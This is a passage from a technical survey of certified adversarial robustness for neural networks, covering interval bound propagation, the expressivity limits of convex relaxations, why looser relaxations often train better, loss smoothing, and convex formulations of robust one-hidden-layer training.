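The construction cuts the graph of $f$ horizontally into slices of height δ/2 and approximates each slice with its own subnetwork. To build a subnetwork, it lays a fine grid over the inputs and adds a "bump" for every grid-aligned box on which $f$ lies above the slice. A bump is a small network that outputs 1 on the whole box and drops to 0 before the next grid points. The subnetwork outputs the sum of its bumps, clipped at 1.

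If $f$ stays well above the slice on the attacker's box $B$, one of the bumps covers all of $B$, and IBP bounds that bump at exactly 1. The bounds on the other bumps may be loose, but these bumps can only add to the sum, and clipping brings the sum back to exactly 1. If $f$ stays well below the slice on $B$, no bump reaches $B$ and the bound is exactly 0. Only slices near $l$ and $u$ can cause errors, at most two at each end, so each limit is off by at most δ.

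IBP can therefore certify a perfect classifier for almost any finite training set. If any two images of different classes differ by more than 2ε in at least one pixel, each class can be given a continuous score that is 1 on the perturbation sets of its own images and 0 on those of images from other classes. A network that approximates these scores with δ = 0.1 has a certified margin of at least 0.8 on every training image. Baader, Mirman and Vechev conclude that if training fails to find an accurate network that IBP can certify, either the network was too small or the optimiser failed.

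However, the required size could be enormous. With only ten grid cells per pixel, each pixel has 55 possible intervals, so a 784-pixel image has $55^{784}$ possible boxes (more than $10^{1364}$), and each may need its own bump. The theorem also doesn't cover accuracy on new images.

#### Other activations, and the difficulty of finding the network

*Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) extends the theorem to "squashable" activation functions. Any such function $t$ can be used to build a function that never decreases and levels off at both ends. The sigmoid already has this shape, and for the ReLU and the ELU, $t(1-t(-x))$ has it. Multiplying the input by a large constant brings the function close to a step, and steps can replace the ReLU bumps. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) addresses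 networks that compute with floating-point numbers instead of exact real numbers.

Finding such a network is hard in general. Suppose we want to estimate the smallest and largest outputs of a network to within δ, where all outputs lie between 0 and 1. For δ ≥ 1/2 this is trivial, since 1/2 is a good enough answer for both. For any smaller δ, Wang and colleagues prove that, under a standard assumption, the problem is harder than NP-complete problems. A fast method for converting any network into one with tight interval bounds would solve this problem, because one pass of IBP through the converted network would give the range. So even a learner who already has a robust network can't expect to convert it quickly into one that IBP can certify. However, the result concerns arbitrary networks, and training can favour functions that are easier to bound.

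### Three points that intervals cannot fully certify

*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) proves a seemingly opposite result. With a positive example at 0 and negative examples at −2 and 2, a classifier can be robust at all three points for every ε < 1, but there is no ReLU network for which IBP can prove this for every ε < 1.

Such a classifier's score $f$ must be positive between −1 and 1 and negative just outside, so $f(-1)=f(1)=0$. The main theorem of Mirman and colleagues implies that if a network has the same output at two points on a line, IBP's output for some interval strictly between them includes that value. Here the value is 0, so IBP fails to certify the example at 0 for some ε below 1.

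A family of small networks shows how this fits with the approximation theorem. For $0<s\le1$, let

$$f_s(x)=1-\tfrac1s\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1+s)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x-1+s)\big].$$

This score is 1 near the origin and falls to 0 at −1 and 1. IBP certifies the example at 0 up to a radius of $1-s/2$, and the other two examples for every ε < 1. The radius at 0 is 0.5 for $s=1$, where $f_s(x)=1-|x|$, and 0.95 for $s=0.1$. We can therefore certify any fixed radius below 1 by making the slope steep enough, but no single network works for all such radii.

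Mirman and colleagues argue that their results explain why certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only about 60% at the time, while ordinary accuracy exceeded 95%. The three-point theorem doesn't support this, because it matters only when examples of different classes are almost exactly 2ε apart, and benchmarks fix ε in advance.

Their result for networks with one hidden layer is more relevant because it holds at a fixed radius. The points lie on a line at intervals of 2, with alternating labels, and the network must output exactly +1 or −1 at each. IBP can't certify any one-hidden-layer ReLU network at radius α on $\lceil 2/\alpha\rceil+5$ or more such points, which is nine points for α = 0.5. Robust one-hidden-layer classifiers exist for these points, but each change of direction in the output needs more units, and once a unit switches on, it stays on for all later points. IBP adds up the errors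 from these units, even though their slopes largely cancel in the true output. A deeper network can clip the accumulated error, as $\mathrm{ReLU}(1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x))$ does.

### When the bounds are exact

In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) study continuous piecewise linear functions, the kind that ReLU networks compute. They ask which of these functions have a network whose relaxation bounds equal the true range on every box.

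| Relaxation | Monotone, one input | Convex, one input | Any, one input | Maximum of two inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | yes | no | no | no |
| DeepPoly with a fixed lower slope | yes | yes | left open | no |
| Triangle | yes | yes | left open | no |
| Joint hull of a layer | yes | yes | yes | yes |

IBP can give exact bounds for increasing functions because a network can build them from clipped steps. Every step is lowest at the left end of an interval and highest at the right end, so adding the steps' bounds gives the range of the sum. In $|x|=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ on $[-1,1]$, the two units peak at opposite ends, so IBP gives a maximum of 2 instead of 1. The triangle relaxation bounds the units above by $(1+x)/2$ and $(1-x)/2$, which add up to the correct maximum of 1.

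A tighter relaxation can also be exact for more networks that compute the same function. A network can compute a convex function with ten kinks using one unit per kink, and each unit can be active to the left or right of its kink, which gives 1,024 networks. The triangle relaxation is exact for all of them, while DeepPoly with a horizontal lower line is exact for only one network of this general form.

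With two inputs, even the triangle relaxation fails to give the exact range of a function as simple as the maximum of $x$ and $y$, which equals $y+\mathrm{ReLU}(x-y)$. On $[0,1]^2$, the relaxation's upper bound on the ReLU term is $(x-y+1)/2$, so the total can reach 1.5 at $(1,1)$, although the true maximum is 1. Since the function increases in both inputs, evaluating it at two corners of the box gives the exact range without any relaxation.

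Baader, Müller and colleagues prove that no other finite ReLU network avoids the problem. Any such network is linear on each of finitely many regions, so there is a small box on the diagonal where every unit either never switches or switches exactly where $x=y$. On this box, one can merge the units layer by layer, without loosening the triangle bound, until only $y+\mathrm{ReLU}(x-y)$ is left, whose bound is loose.

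However, the box may be tiny, and the error shrinks with it. On a square of side $s$ centred on the diagonal, the triangle bound for $y+\mathrm{ReLU}(x-y)$ is too high by $s/2$. This is consistent with the approximation theorem, which allows the bounds to differ from the true range by an error δ that can be as small as we like, even for IBP. Certification only requires a positive lower bound on each margin, so a small enough error does not prevent it.

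### Multi-neuron relaxations

Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, study an idealised relaxation that takes the joint convex hull of each layer's inputs and outputs. This is tighter than any practical method that works layer by layer, but it can still be loose. Let $x$ range from −1 to 1, let the first layer output $p=\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)$ and $q=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, and let the rest of the network compute

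$$2|p-1|+2\big|q-\tfrac12\big|.$$

The true minimum is 1. But $(p,q)$ is $(0,0)$ at $x=-1$ and $(2,1)$ at $x=1$. The hull therefore contains their average, $(1,\tfrac12)$, where the output is 0. The next layer's constraints can't exclude this point because they must hold for every point in the hull.

Increasing the output weights makes this error arbitrarily large. Mao and colleagues also construct networks whose relaxed range is wider than the true range by any chosen factor. Hulls that span several layers have the same problem unless they cover the whole network. If they span any smaller fixed fraction of the depth, we can add layers between the network's two halves that copy their input, until no hull covers both the origin of $p$ and $q$ and their later use.

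These theorems are about particular networks, so they don't show that any function is out of reach. The example computes the same function as

$$1+2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)+4\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(x-\tfrac12\big),$$

and for this network even IBP gives the exact minimum of 1.

Mao and colleagues offer two ways to restore exactness. One is to clip the output $y$ to its true range $[m, M]$ by adding units that compute $m+\mathrm{ReLU}(y-m)-\mathrm{ReLU}(y-M)$. The joint hull is then exact for any network on the chosen input set. This is impractical, as they acknowledge, because finding $m$ and $M$ is the verification problem itself.

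They present the result as an advantage over single-neuron relaxations, which can't handle the maximum exactly on every box at once. But the clipping only has to work on one input set, and there the nested version $M-\mathrm{ReLU}(M-m-\mathrm{ReLU}(y-m))$ makes even IBP exact. The maximum of two inputs, $y+\mathrm{ReLU}(x-y)$, gives a fairer comparison. Since $x\le1$ on the unit square, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-y)\le1-y$, so the sum is at most 1. The joint hull includes this inequality and its counterpart on every other box, so its bounds are always exact for this function.

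The other remedy is to split the input set. In the example with $p$ and $q$, one cut at $x=0$ is enough, because $(p,q)$ then follows a straight line on each side and the hull adds no extra points. In general, the bounds are exact if every piece stays convex as it passes through the layers. Mao and colleagues prove that branch and bound never needs more pieces with the joint hull than with a single-neuron relaxation. For a network that computes the maximum of $d$ inputs, the joint hull needs one piece, while the single-neuron relaxation needs $2^{d-1}$, or 512 for ten inputs. The larger count holds if the single-neuron method keeps splitting until every unit is stable. A real verifier can often stop earlier, so the saving may be smaller, and each joint hull takes much more computation.

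### What the theorems predict for training

Loose relaxations don't prevent accurate certified classification of a finite, well-separated training set if the network can be any size. Real networks have a fixed size, and the theorems establish much less about those. Baader, Mirman and Vechev leave open how large a network needs to be and how hard it is for standard optimisers to find it. The limit for one hidden layer suggests that size and depth matter, but it concerns points on a line, and nobody has derived a comparable figure for image classifiers.

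Baader, Müller and colleagues hypothesise that training with a tighter relaxation makes more functions available to a network of a given size, and so could produce better classifiers if the optimisation problems were solved. Mao and colleagues suggest going further and training with multi-neuron relaxations, which researchers had used only for verification. In practice, however, training with the loosest relaxations has produced better networks than training with tighter ones, as De Palma notes.

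Expressivity can't explain this result for the triangle relaxation. With the same limits on each unit, the triangle bound is never looser than IBP's, so it certifies every network that IBP certifies, and its lowest achievable certified loss is no higher than IBP's. If training with triangles does worse, the cause must be either how training searches for the weights or how well the certificates carry over to new inputs.

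## Why do looser relaxations often train better classifiers?

Jovanović and colleagues trained the same small convolutional network on MNIST with five relaxations, then certified each network at ε = 0.3 with the relaxation used to train it. Interval training gave the best result, although intervals are by far the loosest of the five.

| Relaxation | Tightness score | Test inputs certified after training |
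|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP, with linear bounds to the end of training | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ (Wong and Kolter's parallel lines) | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

hBox treats unstable units as IBP does, but for stable units it keeps the exact link between input and output.

Jovanović and colleagues measured tightness on a network of the same design with ordinary training. They tried to certify test images at 100 radii between 0 and 0.07, plotted the percentage certified against the radius, and used the area under the curve as the score. The maximum score is 7, so by these scores CROWN certified about 48% of the images on average across the radii, and IBP about 10%. IBP also scored lowest and CROWN highest on seven other networks.

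The interval-trained network is more robust than the CROWN-trained one. A gradient attack cut the CROWN-trained network's accuracy to 84.3%, below the 86.8% proved with interval bounds for the interval-trained network. Chance doesn't explain the gap, since interval training gave between 85.0% and 86.8% across ten random seeds.

IBP did best in five of six combinations of data set and network, all with strong attackers. Its advantage mostly disappears with weaker attackers. At ε = 0.1, for example, a fully connected MNIST network reached 92.5% with DeepZ, 91.6% with CROWN and 89.5% with IBP.

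### What a perfect optimiser would do

Let $C_r(\theta)$ be the share of inputs that relaxation $r$ certifies for a network with weights θ. Suppose $r_1$ is strictly tighter than $r_2$, so that it certifies every input that $r_2$ certifies, whatever the weights. If $\theta_2$ is the best choice of weights for $r_2$, then

$$\max_\theta C_{r_1}(\theta)\ \ge\ C_{r_1}(\theta_2)\ \ge\ C_{r_2}(\theta_2)=\max_\theta C_{r_2}(\theta).$$

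A learner who could find the best weights would therefore never do worse by switching to a strictly tighter relaxation. Among the five, hBox is provably tighter than IBP. Yet at ε = 0.3, the fully connected network had 57.0% of inputs certified when trained with hBox and 74.0% when trained with IBP.

Jovanović and colleagues conclude that gradient training finds worse weights for the tighter relaxations. The theorem alone doesn't prove this, because certificates from tighter relaxations could instead carry over less well to new images.

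Their additional runs suggest that the optimiser is the likelier cause. On the convolutional network, hBox certified 85.3% of test images after training on half the data and 83.7% after training on all of it, so a shortage of data was not holding it back. Across four other ways of choosing the starting weights, hBox certified between 69.3% and 83.1%, while IBP certified between 85.7% and 86.6%. hBox's strong dependence on the starting weights suggests that the optimiser often reaches a poor solution.

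### Bounds that jump

CROWN gives an unstable unit's lower line slope 1 if $u$ exceeds $-l$ and slope 0 otherwise, so a tiny change in the weights can switch the line and make the bound jump. Jovanović and colleagues and *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024) both illustrate this with a network that outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+w)+1$ for $x$ between −1 and 1, where $w$ is the only weight. Here $l=w-1$ and $u=w+1$, so the line switches at $w=0$. CROWN's lower bound on the output is 1 for $w\le0$ and $w$ for $w>0$, so it drops from 1 to 0 at the switch, although the true minimum stays at 1 until $w$ exceeds 1.

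The jump in this bound can harm training. Suppose training maximises the bound minus $(w-0.25)^2$, where the second term stands for what the rest of the network needs. From $w=-0.5$, gradient ascent moves right, and the objective climbs towards 0.94 as $w$ approaches 0. The next step crosses the switch, and the objective falls to about −0.06. Ascent then continues right and stops at $w=0.75$, where the slope is zero and the objective is 0.5. It doesn't return to the higher values on the left because the gradient to the right of the switch doesn't depend on them. IBP's bound is exact for this network and has no jump, so the same ascent with IBP ends at $w=0.25$ with an objective of 1.

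hBox has jumps where a unit becomes always active. Let two identical units output $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+w)$, and let the network subtract one from the other, so that the true output is always 0. For $w$ between −1 and 1, hBox treats the units as independent and gives a lower bound of $-1-w$. At $w=1$ both units become always active, hBox recognises that they cancel, and the bound jumps from −2 to 0. But just below $w=1$ the gradient points the other way. A learner who follows it lowers $w$ to −1, where the bound is also 0, but only because both units are now permanently off.

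Jovanović and colleagues prove that the bounds of IBP and DeepZ are continuous in the weights for any ReLU network. DeepZ's two lines both have slope $u/(u-l)$, which tends to 1 as $l$ approaches 0 and to 0 as $u$ approaches 0, so the lines merge with the exact relation as the unit becomes stable.

### Bounds that bend

DeepZ has a different weakness, which Jovanović and colleagues call sensitivity. Suppose a unit's input is $wx+1$, with $x$ between −1 and 1 and $w>1$. Its limits are $1-w$ and $1+w$. IBP's upper limit on the output is $1+w$, a straight line in $w$. The upper line of DeepZ and CROWN has height

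$$\frac{-ul}{u-l}=\frac{w^2-1}{2w}$$

at an input of zero, which is a ratio of polynomials. The next layer adds up many such ratios with different denominators, and a common denominator has a high degree. The slopes in that layer are ratios of these sums, which raises the degree again.

Jovanović and colleagues shift all first-layer weights by δ along the gradient and work out how the final bounds can depend on δ. For two hidden layers of 10 units, their formulas give a maximum degree of 600 for DeepZ and CROWN and 210 for CROWN-IBP. The degree is 1 for IBP and hBox, whose bounds are piecewise linear. A high degree permits many local optima but does not guarantee any.

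In one small network, gradient training on DeepZ's bound got stuck at a low value, while training on IBP's bound reached a higher one, even though DeepZ's bound was tighter at every point along the path. Jovanović and colleagues chose this network from a random sample because it showed the effect well. The example proves that training on a tighter bound can get stuck this way, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

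### Testing the two causes

Jumps do occur in realistic networks. Jovanović and colleagues found them for hBox, CROWN and CROWN-IBP in a five-layer MNIST network, both after ordinary training and during certified training. hBox had the most jumps early on, when many units were changing between stable and unstable, and CROWN had more later. By the end of training, networks trained with hBox or CROWN had few jumps left but still performed poorly, which Jovanović and colleagues attributed to damage done earlier.

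IBP is the only one of the five relaxations that is both continuous and insensitive. The ranking therefore fits their explanation, but it would fit equally well with an explanation based on any other property unique to IBP. Changing one property at a time is a better test, and they tried it with many modified relaxations.

Repairing one property usually damaged another. Fixing CROWN's lower line at slope 1 removes the switch between slopes, but it creates a new jump where a unit becomes always inactive and its output must be exactly zero. Keeping the sloping line for inactive units removes that jump, but it makes the bound extremely loose because it allows those units to have negative outputs. Both versions did worse than CROWN, and no modification beat IBP on either of the two MNIST networks tested.

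They also added jumps to IBP itself. One version widens each end of every interval by ω before every ReLU. The other widens each end by an amount that varies between 0 and ω and jumps back $F$ times for every unit the end moves. The second version is tighter but discontinuous. With ω = 2, the continuous version certified 73.4% of inputs. The discontinuous one certified 78.3% with $F=1$, 68.0% with $F=100$ and 11.3% with $F=1000$, where training failed completely. The benefit of the extra tightness therefore outweighed the harm from a few jumps, but not the much greater harm from many.

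However, this experiment does not isolate the effect of the jumps. Between jumps, the widened limit changes $1+\omega F$ times as fast as the original, so a large $F$ also multiplies the gradients by about 2,000 at every ReLU layer, which could ruin training by itself.

### Other explanations

In 2021, Lee and colleagues also blamed the shape of the loss, specifically its lack of smoothness. As Jovanović and colleagues point out, their theory assumes that the loss changes at a limited rate as the weights change. It therefore can't cover hBox, CROWN or CROWN-IBP, whose losses jump. It could still apply to DeepZ, and it is closer to a partial version of the same explanation than to a competing one.

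Another conjecture is that tighter relaxations regularise the network too strongly. Clean accuracy on the convolutional MNIST network gives this some support, since it was 95.9% after IBP training, 92.6% after CROWN and 92.5% after DeepZ. But a search that stops at poor weights would also lower clean accuracy, so these figures can't distinguish between the two explanations.

Starting weights that keep ordinary values stable can make IBP's intervals grow rapidly. Suppose every unit in a layer has 100 inputs with weights of ±0.1 and random signs. The positive and negative terms largely cancel, so typical values keep their size from one layer to the next. But IBP adds the absolute values of the weights, so each layer multiplies the interval's radius by 10. In 2021, Shi and colleagues addressed this growth with special starting weights and a regulariser. According to Kaulen and colleagues, these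 changes shortened the period over which ε is gradually increased and improved the results, and all the leading methods now use the regulariser.

Exploding intervals explain why IBP training is delicate, but they make its success more puzzling because they affect tighter relaxations less. Jovanović and colleagues also tried Shi and colleagues' starting weights with every relaxation. On the convolutional network, IBP still scored highest at 85.8%, followed by hBox at 83.1%, DeepZ at 69.0% and CROWN at 68.6%.

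Uneven tuning could also explain the gap, because researchers have spent years refining interval training. Kaulen and colleagues found that many published settings for certified training were far from the best. But on MNIST, Jovanović and colleagues tuned the learning rate, schedule, regularisation and training radius separately for each relaxation, and the gap remained.

### Interval training makes intervals accurate

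IBP can give tighter bounds than CROWN on a network trained with IBP, and the reverse holds for networks trained with CROWN. Jovanović and colleagues tested convolutional networks at ε = 0.3 using relaxations other than the ones they were trained with. CROWN and DeepZ each certified fewer than half the inputs for the IBP-trained network, and IBP certified none for the CROWN-trained one.

*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) measures how well intervals fit a network by its propagation tightness, which is the width of the smallest box containing all the true outputs divided by the width of the box IBP computes. A value of 1 means that IBP is exact.

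For a network of two linear layers with weight matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ and no activation functions, the two radii are

$$|W_2W_1|\,\varepsilon\qquad\text{and}\qquad|W_2|\,|W_1|\,\varepsilon,$$

where ε stands for a vector with that value in every entry. The true radius allows terms of opposite sign to cancel before one takes absolute values, and IBP's does not. Take the sum of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ near $(0.5,0)$, where both units are active. The sum is $2x_1$, so its true radius is $2\varepsilon$. IBP gives $4\varepsilon$, and the tightness is 0.5. The feature $x_2$ reaches the output along two paths with weights 1 and −1, and IBP fails to cancel them.

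IBP is exact on every box for such a linear network only if all the paths from any given input to any given output have the same sign. If no weight is zero, this condition means that for any two inputs and two outputs, the signs of three of the four overall effects determine the fourth. With $d$ inputs and $d$ outputs, only $2d-1$ of the $d^2$ signs are free, or 19 of 100 for $d=10$. A network that satisfies the condition can therefore represent far fewer functions, which helps explain the low clean accuracy of interval-trained networks.

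Mao and colleagues prove that in linear networks, tightness at the start of training falls polynomially with width and exponentially with depth, and that IBP training raises it. For ReLU networks, they measure tightness around each input for perturbations small enough that the network is linear, and their experiments agree with the linear results. IBP training brought tightness close to 1, while training without intervals hardly raised it. Methods that combine intervals with attacks raised it less than pure IBP and still gave better classifiers, so near-exact intervals are not necessary for robustness. Widening the networks improved the best certified accuracy, but deepening them did not.

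This explains how a loose relaxation can succeed and why it lowers accuracy, but not why tighter relaxations, which don't have to restrict the network as much, do worse.

### Smoothing the loss

If jumps and bends in the loss are to blame, removing them should allow tighter relaxations to win. Balauca and colleagues tried this by replacing the loss $L(\theta)$ with its average over random changes to the weights:

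$$L_\sigma(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta+\xi)\big],\qquad \xi\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I).$$

They prove that the averaged loss has derivatives of every order, even where the original loss jumps, provided the original does not grow too fast. They also argue that averaging makes local optima shallower.

In the one-unit example with CROWN's bound, smoothing with σ = 0.1 turns the drop at $w=0$ into a slope that affects the gradient before $w$ reaches 0. Starting from $w=-0.5$, gradient ascent stops at about $w=-0.17$, where the original objective is 0.82, compared with the 0.5 that ascent reached without smoothing.

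On a small adversarially trained network, noise with σ = 0.000001 left a bad local minimum of the CROWN loss in place, σ = 0.00005 removed it, and σ = 0.0005 flattened the loss so much that the useful minimum disappeared too.

The average can't be computed exactly, so Balauca and colleagues use two approximations. The first, PGPE, needs no gradients. It draws a random change to the weights and compares the loss after adding the change with the loss after subtracting it. Each update averages over 128 such pairs, and directions count for more when their two losses differ more.

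The table shows certified accuracy for a three-layer network with 5,000 to 7,000 weights. An exact branch-and-bound verifier certified all the networks, so none had the advantage of being certified with the relaxation used to train it.

| Data set and ε | IBP, ordinary gradients | CROWN, ordinary gradients | IBP, PGPE | CROWN, PGPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.2% | 90.0% | 87.0% | 91.5% |
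| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.2% | 66.7% | 74.0% | 74.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.7% | 36.7% | 34.1% | 39.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.7% | 23.0% | 21.8% | 22.2% |

IBP won every time when the networks were trained with ordinary gradients, and CROWN won every time when they were trained with PGPE. At the larger radii, however, CROWN's lead was less than half a point, and IBP with ordinary gradients was still better than either method with PGPE. Part of the reversal comes from IBP doing worse with PGPE than with ordinary gradients. PGPE learns slowly, and its runs started from adversarially trained networks. Interval bounds on such networks are usually very loose, so IBP may have had more to improve than CROWN.

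The strongest evidence is the change for CROWN on MNIST at ε = 0.3, where certified accuracy rose from 66.7% to 74.3% and clean accuracy from 85.7% to 91.1% with the same network and relaxation. Better weights therefore existed that ordinary gradient training had not found. This is also evidence against over-regularisation as the explanation, since the relaxation itself did not force the lower accuracy.

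PGPE is extremely slow. One pass through MNIST with CROWN's bounds took 27 minutes on eight graphics cards, even for this tiny network, and some experiments ran for more than a week. The second approximation, randomised gradient smoothing (RGS), averages the ordinary gradients at two randomly shifted copies of the weights. Each step takes only twice as much computation as in ordinary training, and training ran up to 40 times faster than with PGPE.

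RGS has no guarantee for losses that jump, as Balauca and colleagues acknowledge. The gradients on either side of a jump do not reflect it, so averaging them does not help. In the one-unit example, RGS would go over the drop and end at $w=0.75$, as ordinary ascent does. Its success in practice must therefore come from something other than handling jumps, perhaps from making the search less sensitive to small bends.

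On a five-layer CIFAR-10 network at ε = 2/255, RGS with CROWN certified 54.9% of inputs, compared with 45.4% for IBP and 53.8% for MTL-IBP, a leading method that combines attacks with intervals. CROWN with ordinary gradients reached 53.2%, so smoothing added only 1.7 points of the 9.5-point lead over IBP. CROWN's strong result without smoothing fits the finding that tight relaxations do well against weak attackers. On a wider version of the network, the lead of RGS with CROWN over MTL-IBP grew from 1.1 to 3.0 points.

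Smoothing was less successful at ε = 8/255, where RGS with CROWN certified 25.3%, compared with 29.1% for IBP. Starting from the IBP-trained weights raised this to 29.3%, slightly below MTL-IBP's 29.6%. Balauca and colleagues suspect that large perturbations make so many units unstable that a network needs IBP's strong regularisation to be verifiable.

Computation limits the method more than accuracy does. Training the five-layer CIFAR-10 network reportedly took about 350 GPU hours with RGS and CROWN, one hour with IBP and just over three with MTL-IBP. CROWN's bounds required too much computation for the seven-layer networks that produced the best results. On those networks, MTL-IBP reached 63.2% at ε = 2/255, compared with 59.3% for RGS on the largest network it could handle.

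Later work gives more support to this explanation than to smoothing as a remedy. De Palma also attributes the success of loose relaxations to their relative smoothness and continuity, but cites earlier studies for this without testing it again. Kaulen and colleagues still describe interval-based methods as the best available in 2026, but they compare these methods only with one another, so their study neither confirms nor contradicts the gains from smoothing.

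## Can the search for the weights be made convex as well?

Relaxing the attacker's problem gives the learner a bound to minimise, but for a neural network that bound is not convex in the weights, so gradient training can stop at poor weights. For networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, the search for the weights can also be written as a convex problem.

### One weight vector for each pattern

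Such a network has the score

$$f(x)=\sum_j\alpha_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(u_j\cdot x),$$

where a constant feature in $x$ supplies the units' constants. Training is not convex because the score contains products of $\alpha_j$ and $u_j$, and because units switch on and off as $u_j$ changes. Pilanci and Ergen (2020), in *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers*, remove both obstacles.

The derivation starts from a common training objective, a convex loss plus the penalty $\tfrac\beta2\sum_j(\|u_j\|^2+\alpha_j^2)$. Doubling $u_j$ and halving $\alpha_j$ leaves the score unchanged, so the learner can choose the scaling with the smallest penalty. At that scaling $\|u_j\|=|\alpha_j|$, and the unit's penalty is $\beta\|v\|$ with $v=|\alpha_j|u_j$. The unit's score and penalty then depend only on $v$ and the sign of $\alpha_j$.

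To deal with the switching, they list every on-off pattern that a unit can show on the $n$ training examples. Let $d_{ik}$ be 1 if pattern $i$ is active on example $k$ and 0 otherwise. A unit with pattern $i$ contributes $d_{ik}\,v\cdot x_k$ to the score of example $k$, up to sign, and this is linear in $v$. With a vector $v_i$ for positive output weights and a vector $w_i$ for negative ones, training becomes

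$$\min_{v,w}\ \sum_k L\Big(\sum_i d_{ik}(v_i-w_i)\cdot x_k,\ y_k\Big)+\beta\sum_i\big(\|v_i\|+\|w_i\|\big)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad (2d_{ik}-1)\,v_i\cdot x_k\ge0,\qquad(2d_{ik}-1)\,w_i\cdot x_k\ge0.$$

The constraints keep each vector consistent with its pattern. One vector per pattern and sign is enough, because two vectors that satisfy a pattern's constraints can be replaced by their sum, which also satisfies them and has a penalty no larger than theirs combined. The group penalty acts on whole vectors and tends to set most of them to exactly zero. Each nonzero $v_i$ becomes a hidden unit with $u=v_i/\sqrt{\|v_i\|}$ and $\alpha=\sqrt{\|v_i\|}$, and each nonzero $w_i$ becomes a hidden unit with a negative output weight.

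Pilanci and Ergen prove that this program has the same optimal value as the original problem if the network has at least $m^*$ hidden units. Here $m^*$ is the number of nonzero vectors in the solution, which need not exceed $n+1$. For a narrower network, the program's optimal value is only a lower bound on that of the original problem.

The difficulty is the number of patterns, $N$. If the data matrix has rank $r$, which is at most the number of features, then

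$$N\ \le\ 2\sum_{k=0}^{r-1}\binom{n-1}{k}\ \le\ 2r\Big(\frac{e(n-1)}{r}\Big)^r.$$

For three points on a line plus a constant feature, $r=2$ and there are six patterns: a unit can be active on all the points, on none, or on one or two points at either end. With 100 examples, the sum allows 200 patterns for $r=2$ and about 4 trillion for $r=10$. The running time is polynomial in $n$ for a fixed rank but exponential in the rank. Pilanci and Ergen cite a hardness proof to argue that the exponential dependence on rank can't be improved unless P = NP, but the proof concerns networks with two hidden units, usually fewer than their theorem requires.

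Small convolutional filters keep the rank low, since a 3 × 3 filter has only nine weights. *Implicit Convex Regularizers of CNN Architectures* (2020) gives convex programs for training certain two- and three-layer convolutional networks, and these can be solved in time polynomial in all parameters. *Convex Relaxations of ReLU Neural Networks Approximate Global Optima in Polynomial Time* (2024) gives an approximate solution instead, within a logarithmic factor of the optimum when the training data are random. Neither result covers training against an attacker.

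### Adding the attacker

If the attacker moves an example across the line where a unit switches, the unit's pattern changes and the convex program computes the wrong score. Bai, Gautam and colleagues (2021), in *Practical Convex Formulation of Robust One-hidden-layer Neural Network Training*, therefore require every pattern to stay valid over the whole perturbation set. If pattern $i$ is active on example $k$ and the attacker may change each feature by up to ε, then $v_i\cdot(x_k+\delta)$ must not be negative for any permitted δ. Its smallest value is $v_i\cdot x_k-\varepsilon\|v_i\|_1$. The inactive case is the same with the sign reversed, so the two together give

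$$(2d_{ik}-1)\,v_i\cdot x_k\ \ge\ \varepsilon\|v_i\|_1,$$

with a matching constraint for $w_i$. The norm should leave out a constant feature, which the attacker can't change.

No unit now switches inside any training example's box. Within the box of example $k$, the network is a linear classifier with weights

$$\theta_k=\sum_i d_{ik}(v_i-w_i).$$

The worst attack on a linear classifier lowers the margin by $\varepsilon\|\theta_k\|_1$, so the robust hinge program is

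$$\min_{v,w}\ \frac1n\sum_k\Big[1-y_k\,\theta_k\cdot x_k+\varepsilon\|\theta_k\|_1\Big]_+ +\beta\sum_i\big(\|v_i\|+\|w_i\|\big)$$

subject to the robust constraints. It is convex, because $\theta_k$ is linear in the unknowns. Bai and colleagues derive a similar program for the squared loss.

The program computes the exact worst-case loss on each training example for the network it returns. But the learner can choose only among networks whose units never switch inside a box. So if the network is wide enough, the program's optimum is an upper bound on the optimum of the adversarial training objective.

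This restriction can exclude every good classifier. Suppose negative examples surround a positive one in the plane, and their boxes overlap to form a closed ring. Each unit switches along a line, and any line that enters the ring's interior cuts through a box, so no unit may switch there. The score is therefore linear over the ring and everything inside it, which makes the score at the centre an average of the scores at two opposite points of the ring. If the network classifies both points correctly, it misclassifies the positive example. Without the restriction, a wide enough ReLU network can classify every box correctly if the positive example's box doesn't touch the ring.

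The restriction matters less when the boxes are small. *Efficient Global Optimization of Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022) notes that the gap between the convex and the original robust problem shrinks as ε approaches zero.

Bai and colleagues also list patterns that appear only on altered data, but these can't help. The robust constraints also cover the unaltered data, so if no unit produces a pattern on the unaltered data, the vectors for that pattern must be zero.

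### What sampling costs

When data has many features, there are too many patterns to list. Pilanci and Ergen suggest drawing random weight vectors, recording the patterns they produce and setting the vectors for all other patterns to zero. This can only raise the optimum, so the robust program still gives an upper bound, but a looser one.

Bai and colleagues give a guarantee for this step. Choose two numbers ψ and ξ between 0 and 1, and sample at least

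$$\frac{n+1}{\psi\,\xi}-1$$

patterns. With probability at least $1-\xi$, the chance that one more random pattern would lower the optimum is then at most ψ. The required number grows linearly with $n$ and does not depend on the rank. For 600 examples and ψ = ξ = 0.1, it is 60,099.

The theorem limits the chance of an improvement but not its size. Many patterns that are each rare could together lower the optimum substantially. Bai and colleagues argue that applying the theorem repeatedly shows the solution is nearly optimal. However, the probabilities of an improvement add up with each extra pattern, and the number of missing patterns can be enormous.

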